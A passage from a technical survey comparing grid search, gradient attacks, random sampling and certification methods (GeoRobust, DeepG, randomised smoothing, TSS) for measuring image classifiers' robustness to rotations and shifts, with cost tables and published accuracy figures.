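*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) combines several kinds of change to a picture, such as hue, brightness and rotation. A well-tuned gradient search with five starts and ten steps fooled the classifier more often than grid search did. The grid was at a disadvantage because its number of points multiplies with each kind of change. Five values for each of five kinds already make 3,125 points and still leave wide gaps. Brightness and hue probably also give a smoother loss landscape than rotation does. The result shows that gradient ascent can beat a coarse grid when there are more parameters, but not that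 it can beat a dense grid over the three parameters of rotation and translation.

### Starting the gradient search from the grid

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two searches. Grid search can find the right basin, and gradient ascent can then climb the last part of the slope:

1. Run the full grid on each image, and record the answer and the loss at every point.
2. If the classifier is wrong at any point, count the image as an error.
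3. Otherwise, start spatial PGD from the grid point with the highest loss.
4. Check the answer at every point that the gradient search visits, and count the image as an error if any answer is wrong.

The combined attack tries every grid point and then others. If the evaluator keeps the best point, the extra points cannot raise accuracy or lower the highest loss found, so the attack is never weaker than the grid alone. A search that returns only its last point loses this guarantee, because a fixed step can move it past a peak that the grid had already hit.

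In the example with the narrow peak, the grid search missed the error at 11 degrees. But the loss at 10 and 12 degrees is 0.60, higher than at any other grid point, so the gradient search starts at one of them. From 10 degrees, a single step of 0.3 degrees raises the loss to 0.90, which is an error. Combining grid and gradient search would find this peak wherever it lay between two grid points, because its basin is 3 degrees wide and the grid points are only 2 degrees apart.

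The method fails when gradient ascent from the grid point with the highest loss leads to a local maximum where the model still classifies the image correctly. Starting from the five or ten points with the highest loss reduces this risk. Ranking the points by the score difference instead of the cross-entropy loss would also help, since the aim is to make the model misclassify the image.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this combination of grid search and gradient ascent on rotations and translations. The standard grid does leave errors for it to find, since the 7,500-point grid of Yang and colleagues lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points more. The standard grid misses more errors on ImageNet, but its 12-pixel gaps there may also be so wide that gradient ascent from the nearest grid point would often reach the wrong local maximum.

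## Random sampling and the cost of each attack

Worst-of-k tests k random transformations of each image, and an evaluator who checks every answer counts the image as an error if any answer is wrong. If a share q of the attack space fools the classifier on an image, one draw misses with probability 1 − q. The draws are independent, so all k miss with probability (1 − q)^k, and at least one finds an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The same formula applies to random restarts of spatial PGD, except that q is then the share of the attack space from which PGD reaches an error.

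Ten draws therefore find an error 89% of the time if q = 0.2, but only 10% of the time if q = 0.01.

| q | 10 draws | 100 draws | 775 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 54% | 2,995 |

Engstrom and colleagues write that worst-of-k becomes less like a single random choice and more like grid search as k grows. With 775 draws it needs as many model evaluations as the standard grid, but the two attacks miss different errors. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image fails only in a region 1.5 pixels wide in each direction and 2 degrees wide in rotation. The grid always hits a region of this size, because its gaps are no wider, while 775 random draws hit it 80% of the time. If the region is half as wide in every parameter, the grid hits it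 12.5% of the time and random sampling 18%. The grid loses its advantage because about two-thirds of its points lie on the edges of the attack space. It also misses the same regions every time, whereas random sampling eventually finds any error region if the evaluator keeps drawing.

### How much of the attack space fools a classifier

The formula is only useful if q is known, at least roughly. Engstrom and colleagues measured something close to q by counting the grid points that fool the classifier on each image. On MNIST, about 10% of the images that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered are misclassified at a fifth or more of the grid points. Ten random draws would catch nearly all of these images. The share of grid points isn't exactly q, because the grid samples the edges of the attack space heavily.

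Random accuracy gives another estimate of q. It is the average of 1 − q over all test images, so subtracting it from 100% gives the average q. Dividing that average by the share of images that fail on the grid gives the average q among those images, if q is about zero for the rest.

| Classifier | Average q, all images | Images that fail on the grid | Average q among those | Worst-of-10 errors as a share of grid errors |
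|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 5.8% | 74.0% | 8% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 39.1% | 97.2% | 40% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented 30 | 9.1% | 41.1% | 22% | 49% |
| ImageNet, standard | 36.6% | 68.6% | 53% | 76% |

Ten draws work so well on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier because its failing images fail, on average, across 40% of the attack space. But if every one of them had a q of 0.40, ten draws would find 99% of the errors, not 82%. The values of q must be very uneven, with some images failing almost everywhere and others only in a small corner. (On ImageNet, the 24% of images that the classifier gets wrong unaltered probably account for many of the high values.)

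Worst-of-10 mostly misses images with small error regions. Training on transformed images leaves a larger share of the remaining errors in such regions, so worst-of-10 finds only about half as many errors as the grid on the augmented CIFAR-10 classifier. It therefore gives a poor estimate of robust accuracy for the classifiers an evaluator is most likely to compare.

### Counting passes through the network

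Nearly all of the computation in an attack comes from running the network. A forward pass computes the network's output for one image, and a backward pass uses backpropagation to compute the gradient. For each test image, the standard grid needs 775 forward passes, spatial PGD needs 200 forward and 200 backward passes, and worst-of-10 needs 10 forward passes.

Comparing these requires an assumption about how much compute a backward pass takes. The table gives the total in forward passes, assuming a backward pass takes either the same compute as a forward pass or twice as much. Equal compute is the better guess here because an attack needs only the slopes that lead back to the image. Backpropagation during training also computes a slope for every weight in the network, which roughly doubles the work.

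| Attack | Cost per image, equal | Cost per image, double | 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Spatial PGD, 200 steps | 400 | 600 | 4 to 6 million |
| Standard grid | 775 | 775 | 7.75 million |
| 7,500-point grid | 7,500 | 7,500 | 75 million |

The grid takes 1.3 to 1.9 times as much compute as spatial PGD, so an evaluator with enough compute for 200 gradient steps usually has enough for the grid. Spatial PGD takes 40 to 60 times as much compute as worst-of-10 but finds fewer errors. With the compute spatial PGD uses, the evaluator could instead draw 400 to 600 random transformations. When q = 0.01, increasing the number of draws from 10 to 400 raises the chance of finding an error from 10% to 98%.

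These numbers are manageable for small images. On hardware that processes 10,000 small images per second, the standard grid would take 13 minutes for the CIFAR-10 test set, spatial PGD 7 to 10 minutes, and worst-of-10 ten seconds. The attacks take longer on ImageNet because its validation set has 50,000 images, so the grid needs 38.75 million forward passes, and because each pass runs a larger network on a larger image.

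Yang and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 networks for 80,000 steps with 64 original images per step, or 5.12 million images. Without any search, each image needs one forward and one backward pass, so training takes as much computation as 10 to 15 million forward passes. Testing the network on the standard grid takes at least half as much computation as training it, and testing on the 7,500-point grid takes five to seven times as much. They also average their results over five networks per method, which multiplies the computation by five and probably explains why they used the finer grid for only a few comparisons.

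### Stopping early, batches and access to the model

Stopping at an image's first error saves less computation when the classifier is more robust. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, ten random draws are enough to cause an error on about 80% of the images. An evaluator who draws up to 775 transformations per image and stops at the first error therefore needs at most about 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 775 = 163 draws per image on average, a saving of nearly 80%. The augmented CIFAR-10 classifier gets 58.92% of the images right at every point of the grid, so a grid search needs at least 457 passes per image on average, and stopping early saves at most 41%. On the augmented MNIST classifier, it saves at most about 4%.

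Modern hardware can process many images in one batch. The evaluator knows all 775 grid transformations in advance and can run them together. Spatial PGD must finish each step before it starts the next, so 200 steps on a single image take 200 sequential rounds. On a large test set, the evaluator can remove most of this disadvantage by filling each batch with different test images. A gradient attack also has to keep the network's intermediate results in memory for the backward pass, so its batches may have to be smaller.

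Putting all 775 versions of an image in one batch prevents early stopping, because the model processes every version before any result is available. A compromise is to test every image on 25 grid points, drop any image the model misclassifies, and continue with the next 25 points.

Worst-of-k, like grid search, needs only the classifier's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore treat worst-of-10 as a baseline for black-box attacks, which work without access to the network's internals. Worst-of-10 makes only ten queries, none of which depends on the results of the others.

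An attacker can estimate a gradient through queries alone by moving each parameter slightly up and slightly down and comparing the losses. This takes two queries per parameter, so one step takes six queries for the three parameters of a rotation and translation, and 200 steps take 1,200, more than the 775 in the standard grid. If a paid service charged a tenth of a cent per query, testing 10,000 images would cost $12,000 with estimated gradients, $7,750 with the grid and $100 with worst-of-10.

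### Adding scale, shear and other parameters

Grid search is practical for rotations and translations because they have only three parameters. With m values for each of d parameters, a grid has m^d points. Adding five values of scale to the standard grid increases it from 775 points to 3,875, and also adding five values of shear (which slants the picture) increases it to 19,375.

The standard grid averages about nine values per parameter. The table shows how long a search at this density takes as parameters are added, on hardware that processes 10,000 images per second. The last column shows how many values per parameter are possible with a limit of 10,000 points per image.

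| Parameters | Grid points at 9 values each | Time for 10,000 test images | Values each with 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 12 minutes | 21 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 1.8 hours | 10 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 16 hours | 6 |
| 6 | 531,441 | 6 days | 4 |

For a whole test set, grid search therefore stops being practical at around five parameters. An evaluator with more time could search six, or test only a few hundred images, but each further parameter multiplies the number of grid points by nine. A coarser grid takes less time but leaves wide gaps between the values tested, since four values over a 60-degree range are 20 degrees apart.

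The number of parameters does not appear in the formula for random sampling, so a new parameter requires more draws only when the errors depend on it. If the errors don't depend on scale, adding scale leaves q unchanged and random sampling needs no more draws than before, while a grid with five scales needs five times as many evaluations for the same result. If an error occurs only within a fifth of the range of scales, q falls to a fifth of its previous value and the evaluator needs about five times as many draws.

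### Searching the pose of three-dimensional objects

The experiments in *Strike (with) a Pose* vary six parameters, three rotations and three translations of a 3D model that software renders as an image. For each of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, the researchers drew a million random poses under each of three lighting conditions and ran Inception-v3 on the images. A grid of a million points would have only ten values per parameter, with angles 36 degrees apart. That would be far too coarse, because when the researchers started from poses the network got right and changed one parameter at a time, the smallest turn that caused an error was typically only 8 to 10 degrees.

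Errors were still easy to find. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of random poses, so q was about 0.97 and a single draw was nearly always enough. This is largely because the attack space includes vehicles that are upside down or far away, and the researchers consider it ill-posed to ask for the right class in an arbitrary pose. The 3.09% is therefore not comparable with accuracy over rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of a few pixels.

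The researchers therefore compared search methods on the harder task of making the network choose a particular wrong class. For each object, they ran 50 trials for each of the 50 most frequent wrong classes. Every trial started from the best pose found in a preliminary random search, followed by 100 steps of one of three methods.

| Method | Trials that reached the chosen class (median) | Highest probability of that class (median) |
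|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimated from small changes in pose | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient computed through the rendering software | 32% | 0.22 |

Estimated gradients succeeded more often than random search in 100 steps, but they also used more pictures, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better when both use the same number. The gradient search writes each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it has nine parameters and needs 18 pictures per step, or 1,800 in all. Random search used 100. If a second round of 100 random draws had the same independent 78% chance of success, at least one of the two rounds would succeed 95% of the time. That figure is too high, because some targets are harder than others and the second round would mostly be run on the hard ones.

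It does show that gradient steps can help when random search has first found a promising starting point. The 32% for computed gradients is harder to interpret because that method used different rendering software with different lighting. This software was also several orders of magnitude slower, and a count of network passes does not include that extra time.

Point clouds allow a cleaner test of rotation because they describe an object as a list of points in space, which can be turned without interpolation or lost corners. *ART-Point* (Wang, Yang and Tao, 2022) uses a gradient search over all three-dimensional rotations of a point cloud. The search starts from a random rotation. Each step computes the slope of the Carlini-Wagner loss for a turn about each of three axes, then turns the object by 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees) about the axis with the steepest slope.

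On the PointNet network, the average loss was 5.13 for random rotations and 13.49 after ten gradient steps. Ten steps can turn the object by at most 5.7 degrees, so either the loss is very steep or the attack ran for more than ten steps. Wang and colleagues also mention ten "epochs" of gradient descent. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-made objects in 40 categories.

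| Network | Trained on | One random rotation | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Random rotations | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet++ | Random rotations | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| DGCNN | Random rotations | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| PointNet | Rotations from the attack | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| PointNet++ | Rotations from the attack | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| DGCNN | Rotations from the attack | 90.5% | 91.5% |

On the networks trained with random rotations, the gradient attack finds many errors that a single random rotation misses, so gradient ascent can work with only three parameters in some settings. On the networks trained against the gradient attack, however, it finds fewer errors than a single random rotation does, so their accuracy under this attack is not evidence of worst-case robustness. This is probably because gradient attacks produce a narrow set of rotations that a network can learn to handle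 specifically, a problem Wang and colleagues raise about training.

Ten gradient steps take about as much computation as 20 to 30 random draws, but the study includes no worst-of-20 random attack to compare them with, and no grid search. A grid over all rotations at 10-degree spacing has about 23,000 points, which is feasible for a few hundred objects, while 2-degree spacing would require 2.9 million.

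### Why training uses cheaper searches

Training a classifier on the worst transformation of each image can make it more robust. The network changes between uses of an image, so the search for the worst transformation has to run again each time, which adds computation to every training step.

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training. They count ten forward passes and one backward pass, where ordinary training needs one of each. Training therefore takes 5.5 times as long if both kinds of pass take the same time, and 4 times as long if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. The first figure rises to exactly six if the software runs the chosen image through the network again before the backward pass. On ImageNet, grid accuracy was 52.76% after worst-of-10 training, compared with 32.90% after training on single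 random transformations.

They rule out a full grid because it would multiply training time by a factor close to the number of grid points, which can easily be 100 or 1,000. For the 775-point grid, counting passes gives a factor of about 260 to 390, so a network that normally trains in an hour would need 11 to 16 days.

Yang and colleagues compared worst-of-k with five-step spatial PGD. Training with the latter takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training under either assumption. Spatial PGD is a weak attack on their networks too. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 88.15% under spatial PGD but 77.72% under grid search. Yet among the networks they trained with either search, the one with the highest grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, 78.93%, was trained with spatial PGD. The best network trained with worst-of-10 reached 77.47%.

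Those two networks also differ in how they use the transformed images, so a fairer comparison changes only the search. Of the two penalties, one measures the difference between the predicted probabilities for the original and transformed images (as a KL divergence), and the other squares the difference between their class scores. All figures below are grid accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Search during training | No penalty | Penalty on probabilities | Penalty on scores |
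|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17% | 77.34% | 75.90% |
| Worst-of-20 | – | 77.52% | 76.78% |
| Spatial PGD, 5 steps | 69.74% | 78.89% | 77.80% |

Spatial PGD beats even worst-of-20 with either penalty, but does worse than worst-of-10 without one. Worst-of-10 is also better without a penalty on SVHN (90.35% against 87.29%) and, narrowly, on CIFAR-100. Going from 10 to 20 draws adds less than a percentage point, although Yang and colleagues report that it takes about three times as long. Based on the number of passes through the network, it should take less than twice as long, so something else, perhaps building the transformed images, must have slowed it down.

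They don't explain why a weak attack trains so well. In an evaluation, the attack has to find an image's worst transformation in one search, whereas training attacks each image many times. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 80,000 steps of 64 images use each one about 100 times, each time with a new random start. Five short gradient steps barely move the transformation away from that start, but over the whole of training the starts cover much of the attack space. The gradient steps may then help the penalty by pointing it at the directions in which the network's output changes fastest.

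The penalty also improves grid accuracy more than the search does. With the penalty on probabilities, a network trained on one random transformation per image reached 73.50%, higher than worst-of-10 training without a penalty, and used a fraction of the computation.

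## Global optimisation and certified bounds

Grid accuracy can only overestimate robust accuracy, and a grid search gives no sign of how large the overestimate is. An evaluator can narrow the uncertainty from either side. A better search finds errors that the grid missed, which lowers the upper bound. A proof that the classifier is right on an image throughout the attack space adds that image to a lower bound, the certified accuracy. Together they give

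certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

Images with neither a proof nor a known error make up the difference between the two ends.

### How GeoRobust chooses where to search

GeoRobust, the search that did best on the runway pictures of Theau and Ducoffe, comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. It adapts DIRECT, a general optimisation method from 1993, and needs only the classifier's scores. It looks for the transformation with the lowest margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin is an error. The search runs as follows:

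1. Rescale every parameter's range to length 1, so that the attack space becomes a box with the unaltered image at its centre. Run the classifier there.
2. Split the box into thirds along each of its longest sides. This takes two new queries per side, each a third of the side's length from the centre.
3. Record each new box's size (half its longest side) and the margin at its centre.
4. Select the boxes that could contain the worst transformation, and return to step 2 with those.

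Step 4 uses a limit K on how fast the margin can change. If the margin at a box's centre is m and the box has size s, the margin inside the box can't fall below m − K · s. If K were known, the search would divide the box with the lowest bound. DIRECT runs without a value for K, so it selects every box that would have the lowest bound for some positive K.

| Box | Margin at centre | Size | Lowest possible margin if K = 5 | If K = 20 |
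|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.17 | 1.15 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| C | 1.9 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Box B is lowest for small values of K and box A for large ones, so DIRECT divides both. Box C is never lowest, because B has the same size and a lower margin. DIRECT also skips boxes that could improve on the best result only negligibly.

A large enough K always favours one of the largest boxes, so the search eventually divides every box. It therefore can't stay stuck at a local maximum of the loss as gradient ascent does. GeoRobust also selects several boxes of the same size in each round, because a graphics processor can run their queries in one batch. It stops when it reaches a limit on rounds or queries, and a depth limit sets the smallest box it will divide.

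In the earlier example, the loss has a narrow peak at 11 degrees. Suppose that DIRECT searches from −30 to 30 degrees for the highest loss, dividing one box of each size per round. It soon has nine boxes, each 6.7 degrees wide. The peak lies in the box centred on 13.3 degrees, where the loss is only 0.13, lower than at any other centre, so DIRECT divides this box last. The division adds a query at 11.1 degrees, where the loss is 1.49, and the search finds the error. By then it has tried all 27 points of a grid with 2.2-degree gaps. DIRECT saves queries when the loss at nearby points helps to locate an error, which it does not do here.

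### Results against grid and random search

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with grid search and random draws on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a natural accuracy of 74%. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. The table gives the model's accuracy under each search and the number of queries per image.

| Parameters | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid |
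|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667 queries) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Rotation and shifts | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Shifts and scale | 57% (1,170) | 60% (6,000) | 57% (10,000) |
| All of these | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

On rotation and shifts, GeoRobust reports an accuracy 3 percentage points below that of a grid with eight times as many points. If that grid was evenly spaced, its gaps were about 2 pixels and 2 degrees, much finer than the 12-pixel gaps of the standard ImageNet grid. But all the figures are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so the difference may be only three images. GeoRobust also counts an image as robust only if an estimated lower bound on its margin is positive, so it may have counted those three as not robust without finding an error on them.

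With one parameter, the depth limit turns the search into a grid. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust reported the same accuracy as a 2,000-point grid while using 244 queries on average. A depth limit of 5 allows at most 3⁵ = 243 boxes, so the search had apparently divided every box it could. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, this is a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. The 667 queries for rotation in the table are also close to the maximum of 3⁶ = 729. With three parameters the maximum is about 387 million, and choosing which boxes to divide does save queries.

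### Why GeoRobust's lower bound is not a proof

GeoRobust estimates the lowest margin in the attack space from the best box so far:

estimated minimum = lowest margin found − K̂ · (half the sum of that box's sides)

K̂ is the steepest slope between any two points the search has compared, measured in the original units. If the estimate is positive, Wang and colleagues call the image verified. The estimate can be wrong because K̂ may be smaller than the true limit K. It also covers only one box, and they state that this box must contain the true minimum.

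Both problems occur in the narrow-peak example. After nine queries, the highest loss found is 0.494 at −17.8 degrees, in a box that extends 1.1 degrees each way. The steepest measured slope is 0.033 per degree, so the estimated maximum is 0.494 + 0.033 × 1.1 = 0.53. This is below 0.693, so the image would count as verified, although the loss at 11 degrees is 1.60. The true steepest slope is 1 per degree, 30 times the estimate. A real run would continue and find this peak, but would similarly miss a peak that fits between its last queries.

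The method does have a mathematical guarantee. After T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

Suppose K is 20 over the rescaled box. After 150 rounds, the remaining gap is below 0.13 for one parameter but only below 3.8 for three, and reducing the three-parameter bound to 0.13 would take about 3.4 million rounds. The bound also depends on the true K, which is unknown for these networks. Without K, the search is only guaranteed to converge to the worst case if it keeps dividing boxes forever, and a depth limit removes that guarantee.

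The distinction matters in the comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, which varies all four parameters. ResNet-50 classified 54.0% of images correctly under the attack, but GeoRobust verified only 31.1%. For a wider version of the network, the figures were 49.4% and 40.0%, so the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The 54.0% is a valid upper bound on ResNet-50's robust accuracy, while the 31.1% is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The search scales well, taking about 10 seconds per image for a vision transformer with 300 million parameters.

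### Bounding each pixel over a range of angles

A proof of robustness to rotation has to cover infinitely many rotated images. One approach bounds the value of every pixel over the whole range of angles, then calculates layer by layer which scores the network could produce within those bounds. If the correct class always scores highest, the image is certified. If not, the result is undecided, because the bounds also allow images that no rotation produces, and the misclassification may occur only on those.

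Interval bounds, the simplest kind, give each pixel a minimum and a maximum. If one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 as the image rotates from 0 to 10 degrees, while another darkens steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, their sum is always 1. Interval bounds keep both pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 but ignore how they change together, so they allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6. If the network's answer changes when the sum exceeds 1.2, the proof fails even though no rotation in this range produces such a sum.

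DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues published in 2019, preserves the connection between pixels by bounding each one between two linear functions of the angle. If these bounds lie 0.05 above and below the true values, the sum stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and the proof succeeds.

Interpolation makes such lines hard to find. A pixel's value bends each time its source point crosses a row or column of the original picture, so one line fits a wide range of angles poorly. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines on each side. To find a lower line, they

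1. sample transformation parameters and compute the pixel's value at each,
2. fit a line that stays below all the samples and as close to them as possible,
3. bound how far the true value could dip below the line between samples, and
4. lower the line by that amount.

Step 3 needs a limit on how fast the pixel's value changes, like the L in the covering bound for a grid. That L described the network's loss and was unknown, but this limit depends only on the picture and the geometry, so software can compute it.

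Batten and colleagues report that their method settles up to 32% more cases than earlier ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The simpler bounds weaken quickly as the range of rotations grows. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) tuned DeepG to spend about 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, it certified 62.5% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 10.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Interval bounds certified 20.2% for up to 10 degrees and none for up to 30. DeepG was too slow and needed too much memory to run on ImageNet.

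### Smoothing over the angle

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to reason about. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. Since it needs only the network's answers, it works with large networks. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, alter the copies by random rotations or shifts. If the random angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change under any rotation smaller than

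r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of copies assigned to the most frequent and second most frequent classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 degrees and shares of 0.90 and 0.10, r is 15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 degrees.

An attacker's rotation only shifts the bell curve of the copies' angles. If the attacker turns the image by 20 degrees, the angles are spread around 20 instead of 0. The two curves overlap so much that a class with 90% of the votes without the attack must still get at least 73% with it.

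This argument holds only if rotating an image by 20 degrees and then by 10 gives the same image as rotating it once by 30. Interpolation makes the two images differ, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels again. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the overall pixel difference between them by a number E. They then smooth a second time, with random noise on the pixels, so that the inner classifier tolerates any difference up to E.

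The nested smoothing takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, it used 200 rotations of each image and 15,000 noisy copies of each rotation. That is about 3 million runs of the network per image, which took nearly six minutes. The network itself had an accuracy of 56%, and the method certified 25% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The guarantee also allows the error to exceed E on a small share of images.

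On ImageNet, bounding the error over all the attacker's angles took too long, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that the guarantee then holds only against random attacks such as worst-of-10. Their best ImageNet figure for 30 degrees, 16%, is therefore not a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Covering the angles in TSS

TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) avoids rotating the image twice. For rotations, Li and colleagues smooth only with pixel noise, which gives a radius R around a picture within which the answer can't change. The formula is the same as before, with σ now the strength of the noise. They then apply a covering argument:

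1. Choose closely spaced angles across the range, rotate the image to each, and compute R for each of the resulting pictures.
2. Compute M, an upper limit on how far the picture at any other angle can be from the nearest of these pictures.
3. If the answer is correct at every chosen angle and M is below the smallest R, the smoothed classifier is right at every angle in the range.

R and M are both distances between pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. With the CIFAR-10 noise level of σ = 0.05 and shares of 0.99 and 0.01, R is 0.025 × 4.65 = 0.12. This allows very little change between neighbouring angles, so they must be very close together. In one CIFAR-10 setting, Li and colleagues use 556 angles, which would be 0.11 degrees apart over a range of 60 degrees.

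Interpolation error enters when they compute M. They measure the pixel distances at 200 further angles in each gap and add an allowance for the angles in between, again using a limit computed from the picture. The extra angles take little computation because none of this involves the network. They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, because pixels near the edge would otherwise jump in value as the corners enter and leave the frame.

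Each chosen angle needs up to 10,000 noisy copies, though most need far fewer because sampling stops once it is clear whether R exceeds M. Certifying rotations of up to 30 degrees takes 141 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 39 minutes on ImageNet. At that rate, the 500 ImageNet images in the test take about two weeks on one graphics processor.

Choosing the noise level σ involves a compromise between natural accuracy and the share of images certified. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gives a natural accuracy of 55.6% but certifies only 9.8% of images. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers natural accuracy to 46.2% and increases the certified share to 30.4%. Raising it to 1 lowers both, to 32.2% and 20.0%.

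### The attacks on the same classifiers

Li and colleagues also attacked their classifiers, in three ways:

- Random draws angles evenly from the range.
- Random+ draws more of them near the limits, where Li and colleagues expect more errors. Its distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts 41% of draws in the outermost tenths of the range, where even sampling puts 20%.
- PGD starts from a Random+ draw, tries moving each parameter up and down by a tenth of its range, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss. It repeats this ten times.

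This PGD does not compute a gradient, despite its name. Its step is 6 degrees for a range of 60 degrees, so each start explores a coarse grid of angles. The table gives accuracy on 500 test images after 100 starts or draws. The undefended networks have no certificates.

| Dataset and limit | Classifier | Natural | Random | Random+ | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50° | TSS | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
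| MNIST, 50° | Undefended | 98.6% | 12.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | TSS | 83.2% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | Undefended | 88.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 30° | TSS | 82.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 30° | Undefended | 88.6% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 23.2% | – |
| ImageNet, 30° | TSS | 46.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 39.4% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 30° | Undefended | 74.4% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 37.0% | – |

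With only ten starts, PGD is usually the strongest of the three attacks. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network with a 30-degree limit, it lowers accuracy to 25.2%, compared with 31.6% for ten random draws. But each PGD start tests about 20 angles, so ten starts take about as much computation as 200 random draws, and 100 random draws lower accuracy further, to 21.6%. PGD finds the most errors on the undefended ImageNet network, but it uses 20 times the computation of the other attacks.

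Li and colleagues check only the final point of each PGD run, not its starting point, so PGD can do worse than Random+. They suspect that increasing the cross-entropy loss sometimes moves PGD from a misclassified transformation to a correctly classified one.

Li and colleagues did not run PGD on shifts. They write that it is not applicable because the set of shifts is discrete. TSS rounds shifts to whole pixels, so the loss changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This rules out a true gradient attack, but their version of PGD only compares losses at separate points and could have moved by whole pixels.

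An exhaustive search would be better still on CIFAR-10, where their limit of 20 pixels in any direction allows 1,257 whole-pixel shifts. They did run such a search as a baseline and report 65.0%, below the 80.8% that TSS certifies. An exact figure can't be lower than a valid certificate for the same classifier, so the 65.0% is almost certainly for the unsmoothed network. A TSS certificate doesn't apply to the network without its smoothing.

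### Robust accuracy between two bounds

For the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier and rotations of up to 30 degrees, true robust accuracy on the 500 test images lies between 63.6% and 69.2%. TSS certified 318 images, and 346 survived the strongest attack, which used 100 random draws, leaving 28 undecided. The attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 5.6 points, compared with at most 1.0 on MNIST and 7.4 on ImageNet. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so fewer than one of the 318 should be.

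The attack may have missed errors on the 28 undecided images, or the proof may have been too weak to certify them. Missed errors are unlikely to cover much of the range, since 100 draws have a 95% chance of finding an error that covers 3% of the angles. A finer search might settle some cases. Wang and colleagues ran a 2,000-angle grid on the networks that Li and colleagues released and report 66.4% for this setting, which would halve the uncertainty. But they do not state whether they tested the smoothed classifier or the network alone, and they measured a natural accuracy of 81.2% instead of 82.6%, so combining the two results is unsafe.

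In the ImageNet rows, smoothing and the training for it also lowered natural accuracy from 74.4% to 46.2%. Under the strongest attack in each row, the certified classifier is only slightly more accurate than the undefended one (37.8% against 37.0%). Its advantage is that it is provably robust on 30.4% of the images.

These bounds apply to rotation alone. Li and colleagues certify shifts separately, but the two proofs together don't rule out errors that occur only when an image is both rotated and shifted. Such errors were common on Engstrom and colleagues' standard MNIST classifier. The methods that bound pixel values allow combinations, but Fischer and colleagues noted in 2020 that these methods did not yet scale to networks such as ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues' grid accuracies for combined rotations and shifts therefore have no certified lower bound to compare them with.

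## How the choice of attack changes the findings of invariance studies

Without certified bounds for combined rotations and shifts, researchers compare classifiers by their accuracy under an attack. A weak attack overstates this accuracy, but that would do little harm to a comparison if it overstated every classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Let r_A and r_B be the true robust accuracies of two classifiers, and let e_A and e_B be the amounts by which the attack overstates them. Then

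reported gap = (r_A − r_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If e_A and e_B are equal, they cancel and the ranking is correct. If the attack favours the worse classifier by more than the true gap, the worse classifier ranks higher. The results of Yang et al. and Engstrom et al. both include cases of this.

### Adversarial training with and without a penalty

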